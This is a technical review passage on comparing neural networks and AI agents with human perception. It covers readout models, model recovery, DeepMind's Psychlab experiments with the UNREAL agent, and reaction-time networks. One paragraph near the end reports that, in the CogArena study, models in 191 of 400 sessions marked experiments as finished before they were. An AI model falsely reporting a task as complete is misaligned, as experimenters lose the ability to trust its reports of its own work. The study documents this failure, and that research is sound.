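A bound describes what an observer could do with a representation, but animals may do much worse. Stringer, Michaelos and colleagues (2021), in *High precision coding in visual cortex*, recorded up to 50,000 neurons at once in the primary visual cortex of mice. Decoders that combined the neurons could distinguish orientations 0.35° apart, while mice in another laboratory's experiments needed a difference of about 29°. Stringer and colleagues conclude that the later stages that read out these neurons limit the mice's performance, rather than noise in the neurons themselves.

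Hendler and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why a brain might not use the best weights. Connections between neurons change in strength within hours or days, even without any activity, so finely tuned weights would not last. Their model, described earlier, gives the limits that the signal-to-noise ratio approaches in very large populations when the weights have large random errors:

best weights plus errors: σ_g / √(2aκ²)

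equal weights plus errors: μ_g / √(2a(c + κ²))

Here μ_g is the neurons' average preference for the target over the distractor, and σ_g is how much that preference varies between neurons. The noise variance of one neuron is a, the correlation between neurons is c, and κ is the size of the weight errors.

Suppose μ_g is twice σ_g and c is 0.1. With κ = 0.1, the best weights give a ratio about 1.7 times as high as equal weights do. With κ = 0.5, equal weights give the higher ratio, by about the same factor. The best weights use differences between neurons to cancel the shared noise, and random errors disrupt this cancellation more than they affect the average response, which equal weights use.

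Adding more layers or feedback connections with similar errors did not remove the limit. Equal weights are also easier to learn, since neurons only have to keep their connections near a common average strength, whereas learning the best weights generally requires feedback about the right answer. However, the comparison puts trained weights at somewhat of a disadvantage, because the "best" weights are best only for a readout without errors. A system that learned to allow for its errors could learn a compromise.

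This model of a two-choice task does not show which weights any animal uses, but it matters for comparisons between people and networks. If people read out their visual system imperfectly, a network with the same representation and an ideal readout would outperform them. A researcher might then wrongly conclude that the representations differ.

Fitted linear readouts sometimes still match people well. In *Perceptual sensitivity is explained by optimization for ecological tasks*, Saddler, Dau and McDermott (2026) trained a model of hearing to recognize and locate everyday sounds, then used linear classifiers on its activations to estimate 1,632 thresholds. These closely matched human thresholds. They suggest that human thresholds depend on how well a linear rule can separate the sounds in such a representation, rather than on noise in the neurons. If so, the readout is part of the explanation,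 and it would be useful to know how well the match holds with other classifiers.

### Whether fitting picks out the right model

Researchers often fit a readout to human choices and then treat the network that predicts those choices best as the most human-like. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested this reasoning with model recovery, generating the data from one of the candidate models so that the right answer was known.

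The human data came from an experiment with 1,854 photographs of objects. On each trial, a person saw three of them and picked the odd one out. Avitan and Golan used about 4.5 million of these choices and 20 vision models, including convolutional networks and vision transformers.

1. They took each model's activations from its final representational layer and multiplied them by a matrix of fitted weights, which can strengthen, weaken or mix the units. The similarity S of two images is the sum of the products of their transformed activations.
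2. They turned similarities into choices. For images a, b and c, the probability that a is the odd one out is exp(S_bc/T) divided by the sum of the same expression for all three pairs. The more alike b and c are, the more likely the model is to pick a.
3. They fitted the weights to the human choices, then adjusted T so that the model's simulated choices were as variable as people's. A person agreed with the majority of other people on 67.8% of trials.
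4. They made one of the fitted models the "true" one and drew synthetic choices from its probabilities.
5. They fitted all 20 models to these choices from scratch, including the true one, and tested them on choices about new images.

Avitan and Golan ran 600 simulations for each data set size, using each model in turn as the true one. Recovery succeeded if the true model predicted the new choices best.

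With a few thousand training trials, the true model ranked first less than 20% of the time, where guessing would give 5%. It ranked first less than half the time with 100,000 trials, and in under 80% of simulations with 4.2 million. In a larger set of 30 models, the analysis correctly identified whether the true model was a convolutional network or a vision transformer only 70.3% of the time.

The errors were systematic. A ResNet-50 trained on captioned images (CLIP) was often selected when another model had generated the data. Differences in the number of weights do not explain the errors, because giving every model the same number did not improve recovery.

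Avitan and Golan identify two causes. The first is that fitting changes the distances between images in a model's representation. It moved all 20 models towards the human pattern, but some had to change much more than others. Models that changed a lot were harder to recover from their own data. One likely reason is that the fitting procedure penalizes large changes to the original activations. A model that needs a large change has to learn it again from the synthetic choices, and another model that starts closer to the human pattern can fit those choices more easily.

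Models were also harder to recover when their fitted activations varied substantially along more dimensions. Both findings come from a regression across these 20 models, so they show an association but not its cause.

Restricting a readout's fitted weights makes the models easier to tell apart but worse at predicting human choices. Avitan and Golan compared four levels of flexibility, from no fitted weights, through one weight per unit, to the full matrix. Each step improved the prediction of human choices, but recovery of the true model in simulations got worse as flexibility increased. With the full matrix, several models came close to the limit set by human variability, and none was significantly better than all the others.

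The 80% figure applies to this task and this set of models. Most of the decoders described earlier learned from correct answers instead of human choices and had far fewer weights, so they may behave differently in such simulations.

Avitan and Golan suggest testing models on images chosen so that the models' predictions differ, and eigen-distortions and their successors provide such images. These can help a great deal. For example, the models fitted to ratings of distorted images looked almost equally good until people judged the images on which the models' predictions were most extreme. But better images cannot change the fact that the human visual system is never among the candidate models in a real experiment, whereas the simulations always included the true model.

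## Psychlab: psychophysics on a complete agent

Psychlab is a simulated psychology laboratory that Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind released in 2018. Its subjects are agents, which choose their own actions and learn from reward, so the experimenter does not have to write a rule that turns activations into answers. Leibo and colleagues offered this as an alternative to the readouts they had criticized in studies of convolutional networks. They tested UNREAL, a 2016 agent that is long outdated, but the results are still a good test of whether using a complete agent solves the readout problem.

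### A laboratory inside a game

The agent stands on a platform in a three-dimensional game world, facing a large monitor that shows the stimuli. It can look at the monitor, the ground or the sky, and each change of gaze shifts its whole view. It starts a trial by looking at a red cross in the middle of the monitor and answers by looking at a target, as monkeys do in eye-tracking experiments. People do the same tasks by turning the view with a mouse.

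The agent receives a reward of 1 for each correct trial and no other rewards. Leibo and colleagues also tried penalties for wrong answers and small rewards for steps such as looking at the cross, but the agent then learned more slowly and less stably.

Psychlab was built as a laboratory because ordinary game levels require several abilities at once. DeepMind's *Open-sourcing Psychlab* gives the example of a shopper who comes home without an item on the list. The shopper may have forgotten the item or failed to spot it on the shelf, and separate tests of memory and visual search could show which. Psychlab came with eight such tests, all adapted from experiments on people or animals.

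### A staircase that is also a curriculum

Psychlab adjusts the difficulty of each task to the observer, a method that psychophysicists call an adaptive staircase. If the current level is c, the program picks one of three kinds of trial with equal probability:

- a base trial at level c
- an advance trial at level c + 1
- a probe trial at a level drawn at random from 1 to c

At level 3, for example, a third of the trials are at level 4, four ninths are at level 3, and one ninth are at each of levels 1 and 2. After a certain number of advance trials, the observer moves up a level if at least 75% of them were correct. After a certain number of base trials, the observer moves down if fewer than 50% were correct. When a task varies two properties, such as size and contrast, the program keeps a separate level for each. Every three-minute episode starts again at the easiest level.

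In a two-choice task, a guesser will sometimes move up by luck. If the program decided after ten trials, a guesser would reach 75% correct about 5% of the time and fall below 50% about 38% of the time, so they would usually stay near the bottom.

This works like any other staircase for a person, but for an agent it also determines which trials the agent learns from. An untrained agent completes few trials and answers them at random, so it keeps getting the easiest ones. It gets harder trials as it improves. Leibo and colleagues included the probe trials partly to stop it from forgetting the easy ones.

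A drawback is that an agent stuck at one level gets almost no practice at harder ones. This may partly explain its poor accuracy on tiny letters, much as a decoder fitted only to high-contrast gratings may do badly at low contrast.

### UNREAL and its policy

*Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues, 2016) introduced UNREAL as an improvement on an agent called A3C. UNREAL averaged 87% of expert human players' score on a set of three-dimensional game levels, compared with 54% for A3C.

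At each step, UNREAL receives one colour image of 84 by 84 pixels. Two convolutional layers with 16 and 32 filters process the image, and a fully connected layer reduces the result to 256 activations. These go into an LSTM, a recurrent layer with 256 memory cells that carry information from one step to the next. The LSTM also receives the previous action and reward.

The last stage is the policy, which gives each possible action a probability. If hᵢ is the output of LSTM cell i, action k gets the score

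zₖ = bₖ + Σwₖᵢhᵢ

and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A linear decoder for several categories uses the same formula. The policy is therefore a trained readout, although it differs from the decoders described earlier in that the rest of the network learns along with it.

The agent also learns from less information than a decoder that is told the correct answer. Suppose each picks the correct one of two responses with probability p. The decoder adjusts its score by an amount proportional to 1 − p. An agent that learns only from reward makes that adjustment only when it chooses correctly, so its average adjustment is proportional to p(1 − p). This is half the decoder's adjustment when p is 0.5 and a hundredth of it when p is 0.01. Early in training, p can be very small in Psychlab because the agent has to make a series of gaze movements to give an answer.

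To learn more from each experience, UNREAL also trains its layers on extra tasks, which shape the activations that the policy uses. It learns to change the pixels in different parts of its view, to predict from three recent frames whether a reward is coming, and to estimate future rewards from stored experience.

The policy also makes the agent's responses variable, unlike those of a frozen convolutional network, because the agent samples its actions from the policy's probabilities. A3C's training penalizes a policy for being too deterministic, and the researchers set the strength of this penalty. The slope of an agent's psychometric function could therefore depend partly on that setting.

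### One human observer

All the human data that Leibo and colleagues compare with UNREAL come from one expert observer, who was also an author of the paper. One person is enough to show a large effect, and the observer's results reproduced classic findings. But one person's results cannot show how much people differ, so a small gap between UNREAL and this observer might be within the normal human range.

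The observer did some tasks at both UNREAL's resolution of 84 by 84 pixels and 640 by 640. In the version of Psychlab used for these experiments, the game window was larger at the higher resolution, so the difference between the observer's results at the two resolutions reflects the size of the display as well as its sharpness.

People can start after hearing the instructions, but UNREAL did not understand language and had to learn each task from reward. Leibo and colleagues compare it to a laboratory monkey, which may train for months. Such monkeys may be "overtrained", meaning that slow processes such as habit formation affect their results in ways that would not be possible in an hour-long human session. Practice usually lowers thresholds, so overtraining probably does not explain why UNREAL did worse than the observer on some tasks, but it could help explain why it did equally well on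 others.

### Small rings, faint rings and dot patterns

To measure acuity, Leibo and colleagues trained UNREAL to report which way the gap in a Landolt C pointed. Its accuracy rose with the size of the ring in an S-shaped curve, like the human observer's. But UNREAL needed larger rings to reach the same accuracy, even when both saw the display at 84 by 84 pixels.

The images must therefore contain information that UNREAL failed to use. Leibo and colleagues suggest that the convolutional layers lose it because they sample the image too coarsely. The layer sizes make this plausible. The first layer reduces the image from 21,168 numbers (84 × 84 pixels in three colours) to 6,400, the second reduces it to 2,592, and the fully connected layer to 256. But the information could also survive these layers without the policy learning to use it. A decoder fitted to each layer of the trained agent could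 show where the information is lost, but the study did not include one.

UNREAL was less accurate than the observer at moderate ring contrasts and more accurate at the lowest ones, although the paper's discussion describes the effect of contrast as similar in both. Because the two accuracy curves cross, UNREAL would look more sensitive than the observer if the threshold were defined at a low accuracy level, and less sensitive if it were defined at a high one.

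UNREAL came closest to human performance on Glass patterns, which Leon Glass described in 1969. These consist of many pairs of dots, and in the version used here, each pair lies along an invisible circle around a common centre, so people see a swirl of concentric rings. The observer has to tell such a pattern from randomly placed dots. Adding noise dots lowers the pattern's coherence and makes the task harder.

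UNREAL and the human observer both reached 75% correct at a coherence of about 0.5, whether the dots on the grey background were all white or all black. Both failed when each pair had one white dot and one black one. Other researchers had already found this failure in people, but Leibo and colleagues believe they were the first to find it in an artificial system not designed to show it. It may occur because the white and black dots cancel out in a filter that adds up brightness along a line.

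UNREAL could have normal thresholds here despite its poor acuity because the pattern contains many pairs. Leibo and colleagues suggest that combining the evidence from these pairs makes up for errors on individual ones. If the evidence from one pair has a d′ of 0.2 and the errors are independent, the combined evidence from 100 pairs has a d′ of 0.2 × √100, or 2.

### Large targets and an artificial fovea

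The acuity result led Leibo and colleagues to ask whether UNREAL also learns more slowly about small objects. They trained it to look at a letter E that appeared in one of two places. UNREAL learned the task in fewer interactions when the letter was large.

Their explanation is weight sharing. A convolutional layer uses the same filter everywhere, so training adds up the adjustments from all positions. For one weight w, the gradient of the loss L is

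∂L/∂w = Σδₚxₚ

where xₚ is the input that the weight multiplies at position p, and δₚ is how much the filter's output there affects the loss. A letter that covers four times the area contributes about four times as many terms, so the weight could change faster.

This is plausible, but Leibo and colleagues did not test it against a network without weight sharing. Jaderberg and colleagues trained UNREAL with RMSprop, which divides each gradient by its recent typical size. If Leibo and colleagues did too, making every gradient four times larger would hardly change the speed of learning. A large letter could still help by making the useful part of the gradient stand out from the noise. Another possible explanation is that an untrained agent hit the larger letter by chance more often. Psychlab can give a reward when the centre of gaze enters an image, so this would have happened if the larger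 letter had a larger response area.

In a second experiment, looking at a target on the left earned 2 points and looking at a lure on the right earned 1. Either choice ended the trial. UNREAL tended to learn to choose the target when the two were the same size, but to settle on the lure when the lure was larger. Leibo and colleagues had predicted that the agent would learn about the larger object first and then keep choosing it.

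They then enlarged objects in the centre of UNREAL's input to imitate the fovea, a small central area of the human eye with especially sharp vision. They kept most of the pixel rows and columns near the centre of each image and discarded progressively more toward the edges. For example, an image shrunk from 101 rows to 11 might keep the central row and those 1, 2, 3, 8 and 50 rows away on each side.

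For laser tag, a game in which players usually keep opponents near the centre of view, the program rendered images at 168 by 168 pixels and used this method to shrink them to 84 by 84. UNREAL did better on all eight laser-tag levels. This was a practical success for psychophysics, because an experiment on letters had suggested how to improve an agent at laser tag. The improvement is weaker evidence for the theory about large objects, because the new images also contained more detail in the centre. Enlarging the centre of the original images without adding detail would separate the two effects.

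### Search times

In visual search, the observer looks for a target among other items. People find a vertical bar among horizontal ones, or a pink bar among bars of other colours, equally fast regardless of the number of bars. If the target differs from the others only in how it combines colour with shape or orientation, search takes longer with each added item. DeepMind puts the increase at about 50 ms per bar.

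The human observer showed this pattern in Psychlab. UNREAL was also almost always correct, but its response times did not depend on the number of items in any of the three searches. Leibo and colleagues expected this, because a convolutional network applies its filters to every part of the image at once. If a single view was enough, inspecting items one by one would also have left UNREAL less time to earn reward.

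Psychlab measures time in game steps and runs at 60 steps per second for people. At 30 steps per second, the same human response would take half as many steps, so Leibo and colleagues allow only qualitative comparisons between human and agent times. The human increase of 50 ms per item is three steps at 60 steps per second, but UNREAL originally repeated each action for four steps. Its timing may therefore have been too coarse to show the effect of one extra item, but an increase of half a second for ten extra items would be easy to see.

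DeepMind concluded that "agents appear only to have parallel mechanisms". That is too broad a claim to base on one agent that made almost no errors. Smaller or more similar items might have forced the agent to look around.

### Motion, change and tracking

UNREAL performed at chance on three tasks that require combining information over time:

- In random dot motion, some dots move in a common direction and the observer reports which. UNREAL failed at every level of coherence.
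- In change detection, the observer sees an array of coloured shapes and, after a delay, a second array that may differ in one feature. UNREAL failed with any number of shapes and any delay.
- In multiple object tracking, several identical circles move around after some of them have briefly changed colour. The observer then says whether a particular circle was one of those. Most people can track four or five, but UNREAL failed under all conditions.

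A single frame contains no motion, so UNREAL had to use its LSTM to compare frames. Leibo and colleagues conclude that the agent has considerable difficulty learning to integrate information over time.

The Psychlab paper also suggests that the agent might have needed more gradual training. In one motion experiment, monkeys first learned to look at a fixed point, then at a single target, then at a target in the presence of moving dots, and only then to choose a target by the direction of motion. Psychlab's staircase could not replace these steps, because even its easiest trials required a judgement of motion.

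Another possible cause is the limit on how far back training can assign credit. In *Unsupervised Predictive Memory in a Goal-Directed Agent*, Wayne, Hung and colleagues (2018) explain that agents of this type calculate gradients over a fixed number of steps, and can struggle to learn at all if the delay between seeing something and needing it is longer. UNREAL's original settings used 20 steps of four frames each, or about 1.3 seconds, so a reward for detecting a change after three seconds could not directly teach the agent to remember the first array.

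### Whether a complete agent avoids the readout problem

Researchers who test an agent don't have to choose a layer or a distance measure, and the agent gives its answers in the same way people do. An agent's success is also more informative than a decoder's. If an agent can distinguish Glass patterns from random dots, its activations contain the information and the agent uses it.

The experimenter still influences the readout through the reward, the staircase, the available actions and the length of training. Training on a task also changes the whole network. As in Reith and Wandell's study, the result therefore applies to the architecture and not to a network trained differently.

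Failure is as hard to interpret with an agent as it is with a decoder. In the lure experiment, UNREAL could learn to look at a small target and usually preferred it to a lure of the same size, yet it often chose a larger lure that gave half the reward. Someone who saw only those choices might conclude that UNREAL could not see the target, when the fault was in what its policy had learned to do.

The objection to assumptions about readouts also applies to Psychlab, in a different form. Leibo and colleagues replaced a rule chosen by the experimenter with one the agent learns from reward, so a score at chance may mean only that the agent did not learn the rule. One way to check is to train a similar agent differently and see whether it still fails.

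### Later agents on the same tasks

In *Generalization of Reinforcement Learners with Working and Episodic Memory*, Faulkner, Hansen and colleagues (2019) did this with four Psychlab tasks. Their basic agent had an LSTM and a deeper convolutional network than UNREAL's. They tested two additions to this agent, separately and together.

The first was a prediction task during training, in which the agent had to use the LSTM's output to pick out the encoding of an upcoming frame from those of other moments. The second was an episodic memory that stored past activations and retrieved the ones most similar to the current situation.

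The table shows the average reward per episode in training. Episodes had about 50 trials.

| Task | No memory | LSTM | LSTM + prediction | LSTM + episodic memory | LSTM + both | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change detection | 26.4 | 26.4 | 48.4 | 26.2 | 49.1 | 47.6 |
| Recognizing pictures seen before | 26.9 | 27.1 | 26.3 | 42.2 | 49.9 | 49.4 |
| Recalling the direction paired with a picture | 25.9 | 33.4 | 30.8 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
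| Remembering a digit, then where it appeared | 12.7 | 37.2 | 24.2 | 26.2 | 24.2 | 50.0 |

In change detection, the basic LSTM agent scored near chance, as UNREAL had. Adding the prediction task raised its score to the human level. That task added no memory that the agent could use during a trial, so the LSTM was already capable of detecting changes, but training with reward alone had not taught it to. UNREAL's failure is therefore poor evidence that an agent with an LSTM cannot detect changes.

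The basic agent, which scored 26, had still learned to look at the cross and give an answer, but not to compare the arrays. An agent that chose actions at random earned less than 0.1 points per episode on all four tasks, because it almost never completed a trial correctly.

The prediction task could have changed what the LSTM stored, so this result does not show that the basic agent's memory contained the first array and only its policy was at fault. Wayne and colleagues addressed that question in another setting by fitting decoders to agents that had to find their way back to a goal. Their agent, MERLIN, learned what to store by predicting its sensory input. In arenas of 15 by 15 units, decoders could locate the goal from MERLIN's activations with an average error of 1.67 units. Decoders were less accurate with agents that had learned from reward alone. The location was either missing from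 those agents' activations or harder to extract, so the problem was not only in the policy.

The additions did not help on every task. Episodic memory was most useful for the two tasks that an agent can solve by matching the current picture to a stored one. On the digit task, the basic LSTM agent did best, and both additions lowered its score. The averages for the three agents with additions come from only three training runs each and have standard errors of 5 or 6 points, so their order is uncertain. All the agents scored far below people.

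Faulkner and colleagues also tested the agents with new stimuli and longer delays or more trials. In the hardest version of change detection, the agent with both additions scored 43.0 and people scored 46.8. On the digit task, the basic LSTM agent's score fell from 37.2 to 17.5, while people's scores stayed near 50. Stimuli and task size changed together, so the drops could be due to either or both.

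The paper lists delays of up to 128 seconds for training on change detection, but gives 300 seconds as the maximum episode length. If each correct trial earned one point, a score of nearly 50 would require nearly 50 correct trials, which could not fit in one episode with delays that long. The real delays were therefore probably much shorter.

*Semantic HELM* (2023) focused on learning speed. It describes an agent that stores what it sees in a form people can read, and tests it on Psychlab's task of recognizing previously seen pictures. Always giving the same answer on this task earns about 30 points. The agent learned to use its memory within 10 million steps, whereas earlier approaches had needed billions.

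These later studies used Psychlab mainly as a memory benchmark and reported average rewards. Average rewards show that an agent can do a task, but not whether its accuracy falls with the number of objects as a person's does. Leibo and colleagues had built the platform to measure this kind of relationship.

### Agents that follow written instructions

Current multimodal models can read a task's instructions, so they do not need thousands of rewarded trials to learn what the experimenter wants. *CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested such models on ten behavioural experiments in a web browser, two of which resemble Psychlab tasks. Four inexpensive models did each experiment ten times, and a stronger model, gpt-5.6-sol, did each once.

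In a memory task, the models saw 50 pictures and then had to say which of 100 test pictures they had already seen. None of the four inexpensive models did this significantly better than chance in any of the 25 sessions with enough data. In its single session, gpt-5.6-sol passed every statistical test for this task. The same software operated the browser for all five models, so gpt-5.6-sol's result shows that the task was possible through that interface.

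In the random dot motion task, the software gave the model only one screenshot per step, and a single screenshot contains no motion. Fernandez and colleagues conclude that the models received no information about coherence. Consistent with that, three of the four inexpensive models were never significantly above chance overall. But the fourth, gemini-3-flash-preview, was above chance in nine of ten sessions, and its accuracy rose significantly with coherence in four. It must therefore have received some clue to the direction, perhaps from the positions of the dots.

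The models took about twelve times as long as people to respond in this task. Fernandez and colleagues attribute this mostly to the time needed to process each screenshot, so they compare response times only within a session, as with Psychlab's game steps.

Models that follow instructions can also fail in new ways, such as ending an experiment too early. Of the 400 sessions with the inexpensive models, 233 failed at least one check for proper completion, and in 191 of these the model marked the task as finished before it was. Counting the missing trials as errors would have made these failures look like poor perception or memory. Fernandez and colleagues instead left an effect out of a session's score when there were too few trials to test it.

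## Reaction time, gaze and memory in other networks and agents

An ordinary convolutional network does the same amount of computation for every image. One pass through its layers produces an answer, but no response time, sequence of eye movements, memory of an earlier image or decision about when to stop looking. To study any of these, researchers have to add something to the network, and usually also a rule for when processing ends.

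### Stopping when the network is confident

A recurrent convolutional network feeds some of its activations back into its layers, so it can process one image over several steps. Spoerer, Kietzmann and colleagues (2020), in *Recurrent neural networks can explain flexible trading of speed and accuracy*, built one with seven layers and a category readout at each of eight steps. Its answer at any step is the average of the readouts so far. It stops when the entropy of that average falls below a threshold. Entropy is

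H = −Σpₖ log pₖ

where pₖ is the probability of category k. It is zero when one category has all the probability and high when many categories share it. The number of steps is the network's reaction time, so a lower threshold makes the network slower but usually more accurate.

With all eight steps, the network classified 64.4% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 62.7% for the best feedforward network with about as many weights. When Spoerer and colleagues used only the latest readout instead of averaging the readouts across steps, accuracy dropped at the later steps.

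Twenty people pressed a key to say whether the object in each of 96 photographs was animate. Spoerer and colleagues trained new readouts for this question on 899 other images, then chose the entropy threshold whose step counts correlated best with the human reaction times. They tested the result on images and people left out of the fitting. They gave feedforward networks readouts at eight depths, so that the depth at which a network became confident could serve as its reaction time. The recurrent network trained on ecoset, a set of photographs meant to be closer to everyday vision than ImageNet, predicted human times better than every feedforward network did, but less well than the average of the other participants did.

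Spoerer and colleagues suggest that recurrent connections may be essential for understanding human recognition, but the readouts they used weaken this conclusion. The recurrent network's readout carried its output forward to the next step, so it could accumulate evidence. Each depth of a feedforward network had a separate readout without this memory. A recurrent network with random weights also had the accumulating readout, and no feedforward network predicted human reaction times significantly better than it did. Training the recurrent network on ecoset improved the match, so the readout cannot be the whole explanation. Giving the feedforward networks an accumulating readout would show how much of the advantage it accounts for.

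### Repeated noisy passes

Psychologists usually explain reaction times with models in which noisy evidence builds up until it reaches a boundary. As *Benchmarking the speed–accuracy tradeoff in object recognition by humans and neural networks* points out, these models fit human data well but cannot take images as input. In *The neural network RTNet exhibits the signatures of human perceptual decision-making*, Rafiei, Shekhar and Rahnev (2024) feed the output of a convolutional network into such a model. RTNet has the layers of AlexNet, but each weight has a probability distribution instead of a fixed value. RTNet draws a new set of weights, passes the image through the network and adds the output for each choice to a running total. It repeats this until one total reaches a threshold.

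Sixty people identified handwritten digits from 1 to 8 at two noise levels, with instructions to favour either speed or accuracy. Rafiei and colleagues adjusted the noise in RTNet's images to match overall human accuracy and set a separate threshold for each instruction to match human accuracy under that instruction, but they did not fit the reaction times. RTNet's reaction times for individual images correlated with each person's times 79.6% as strongly as the other participants' average times did. The figure for BLNet, the recurrent design from Spoerer's study, was 64.4%.

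These figures combine easy and difficult conditions, which raises the correlations, but RTNet also predicted reaction times better than BLNet within each condition. One likely reason is that BLNet can produce only as many different times as it has steps, while RTNet can draw any number of samples. RTNet has feedback only in its running totals, so a network can match human times well without recurrent visual layers.

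Repeated passes help RTNet only because its weights are noisy, since passes with fixed weights would all be identical. *Emergent mechanisms of evidence integration in recurrent neural networks* reports that extra steps likewise did not improve the answers of networks trained by reward when the noise in an image stayed the same from step to step, although people take longer over such images. The paper suggests that these networks lacked internal noise to average out. Spoerer's network could improve without noise because its feedback changes the computation at each step.

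RTNet's noise also makes its answers vary, though less than people's do. When the same image appeared twice, people gave different answers for 36% of the images and RTNet for 20%. *Using artificial neural networks to reveal the human confidence computation*, a later study with RTNet, lists this difference as a limitation.

### Timing without a decision threshold

Goetschalckx, Govindarajan and colleagues (2023), in *Computing a human-like reaction time metric from stable recurrent vision models*, avoided a threshold altogether. Their recurrent network outputs an amount of evidence for each answer, and its uncertainty falls as the total evidence grows. In the standard form of this method, the uncertainty is

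ε = K / Σαₖ

where K is the number of possible answers and αₖ is the evidence for answer k plus 1. With two answers and no evidence, ε is 2/2, or 1. The network runs for a fixed number of steps, and the area under the curve of ε over time serves as its reaction time. The researchers trained a separate network for each of four tasks, without any human reaction times.

| Task | Network's accuracy | Correlation with human times |
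|---|---|---|
| Are two dots on the same object? | 98% | 0.31 |
| Which basket will a falling ball land in? | 84% | 0.31 |
| Does a path connect two places in a maze? | 99% | Not calculated |
| Is the scene natural or man-made? | 83% | 0.19 |

In the dot task, the network's activity spread outward from the dots until it filled the object. Its reaction times were longer when the dots were farther apart, as people's are. In mazes, its reaction times rose with the length of the path (r = 0.84), as human times did in earlier experiments. The number of junctions on the path affects people but had no detectable effect on the network. Goetschalckx and colleagues suggest that the network may explore many branches at once.

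A network can also learn how long to take. In *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time*, Butkus, Gupta and Kriegeskorte (2026) trained five-step recurrent networks to minimize classification error plus a penalty for time. For each image, the network gives every step a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Its answer is the weighted average of the five steps' answers, and its time is the weighted average of the step numbers.

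The correlation between these times and human reaction times for small photographs in ten categories was 0.299, or 0.258 after controlling for image difficulty. The networks also took longer over partly covered objects, which they had never seen in training. But they were slow to recognize horses, which people recognize quickly. The networks compute all five steps for every image, so a short time means that the answer depends mostly on early steps, not that the network stopped early. The researchers also chose the penalty for time, although not to fit human data.

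Cheng, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) instead trained the number of steps directly on human reaction times, so a good fit mainly shows that the network can reproduce them. Their paper, *RTify*, also describes a version that learns the best trade-off between speed and accuracy without human data. That version also accounted well for human reaction times, which is stronger evidence because the match was a prediction.

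### Stopping rules change the result

All these methods need a rule that turns changing outputs into a time, and different rules can give different results for the same outputs. Suppose a network has gathered evidence of 9 for each of two answers, or 4 for one and 0 for the other. Entropy can then be calculated from probabilities proportional to the evidence plus 1.

| Rule for stopping | Evidence 9 and 9 | Evidence 4 and 0 |
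|---|---|---|
| Either total reaches 8 | Stop | Continue |
| The totals differ by at least 3 | Continue | Stop |
| Entropy is below 0.7 bits | Continue | Stop |
| Uncertainty ε is below 0.2 | Stop | Continue |

RTNet uses the first type of rule, so it can answer when two choices are almost tied. Rafiei and colleagues acknowledge that this is not optimal, but note that human decisions often aren't either. Goetschalckx's ε measures total evidence, so it can be low even when the evidence is evenly divided.

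Measuring reaction time by the area under ε, instead of the step at which ε falls below a threshold, can also reverse which image counts as faster. Suppose ε over five steps is 0.9, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4 for one image, and 0.6, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 for another. With a threshold of 0.5, the network responds to the first image sooner, at step 2 instead of step 3. By area, the second image is faster because its total is smaller (1.7 against 2.5).

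In *Diverse and flexible behavioral strategies arise in recurrent neural networks*, Wierda, Dora and colleagues (2025) measured how much the threshold matters. They trained 200 small recurrent networks to judge whether a series of flashes, clicks or both was faster or slower than 12.5 per second. The networks received the rates as noisy numbers, not as images or sounds. Each network had one output for "high" and one for "low", and a choice counted when the two outputs differed by more than 0.2.

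With thresholds below 0.2, the networks often chose before the stimulus started. With thresholds above 0.25, a relatively large share of trials ended without a choice. Accuracy was highest at a threshold of 0.3 and was above 80% only between 0.2 and 0.35. Wierda and colleagues left trials with early or missing choices out of the psychometric functions, as many experimenters would. The threshold therefore affected both the networks' choices and which trials the functions included.

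Unfinished trials can also be kept and given a fixed reaction time. *Nonlinear feedback modulation contributes to the optimization of flexible decision-making* required two outputs to differ by more than 0.8 for three time points in a row, and recorded a reaction time of 600 ms if this never happened. If a fifth of trials never met the criterion and the rest averaged 300 ms, the mean would be 360 ms with this method and 300 ms if the unfinished trials were left out.

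### Moving the eyes

UNREAL's search times in Psychlab did not depend on the number of items, perhaps because one view of the whole screen was enough. In *Visual Search Asymmetry*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2021) built eccNET, a model that sees clearly only near its point of gaze, so it benefits from moving its gaze. Given a picture of the target and a picture to search, it produces a series of fixations until it finds the target.

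The visual features come from a convolutional network trained to classify ImageNet photographs, and nobody trained the model on search or on human eye movements. The designers set the rest by hand, including pooling over larger areas farther from the point of gaze to imitate the loss of detail in peripheral vision. The target's activations strengthen matching features in the search image, and the model looks next at the location with the strongest response. It does not return to locations it has already checked.

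Gupta and colleagues tested eccNET on six search tasks in which people find one kind of item among another more easily than the reverse, such as a curved line among straight ones. The model showed similar asymmetries. These disappeared or changed when the researchers trained its network on photographs altered to remove or reverse some regularities of natural images. The fixation rules stayed the same, so this is good evidence that learned features contribute to the effect.

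The search times are less direct evidence, because the designers also chose how to convert fixations into time. If each fixation takes 250 ms and ten extra items add two fixations, the slope is 50 ms per item. Assuming 200 ms instead would lower the slope to 40 ms per item without changing the model's fixations. The model also stops only when it finds the target, so it cannot explain how people decide that a target is absent and stop searching.

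### Giving every model the same readout

A model with memory usually has more adjustable parameters than one without, so it may fit human data better just because it is more flexible. Liu, Lu and Kang (2026), in *Old Matches, New Frames*, controlled for this in a study of depth perception. They compared nine ways of using visual evidence over time, all with the same fixed first stage, a standard model of how cells combine signals from the two eyes. The method would also work with a trained convolutional network in place of that model.

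The human data came from ten observers who judged the depth of random-dot patterns. In some patterns, dots that were light in one eye's image were dark in the other's. When the dots changed rapidly, observers looking directly at such a pattern tended to see the depth reversed.

Each of the eight models that use time supplied two quantities to a readout with seven fitted parameters. Liu and colleagues gave all eight the same four candidate time constants and the same number of fitting attempts. They fitted the models to all but one of the rates at which the dots changed, then predicted accuracy at the remaining rate. The table gives the typical error for some of the models, in percentage points of accuracy.

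| Model | Fitted readout parameters | Error |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 3 | 12.6 |
| Average of recent outputs | 7 | 12.6 |
| Corrects false matches whether or not the dots have changed | 7 | 11.4 |
| Corrects false matches only while the same dots are visible | 7 | 10.3 |

The second row is a useful control because adding four parameters did not improve the predictions. The best model subtracts evidence for a depth that the two images do not support, but only if the dots that produced that evidence are still visible a short time later. When the dots change quickly, the model subtracts little of the false evidence and predicts reversed depth, as people report.

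The data could not show whether people track the dots themselves. Liu and colleagues replaced the model's comparison of successive images with a formula that uses only timing:

max(0, 1 − δ/T)

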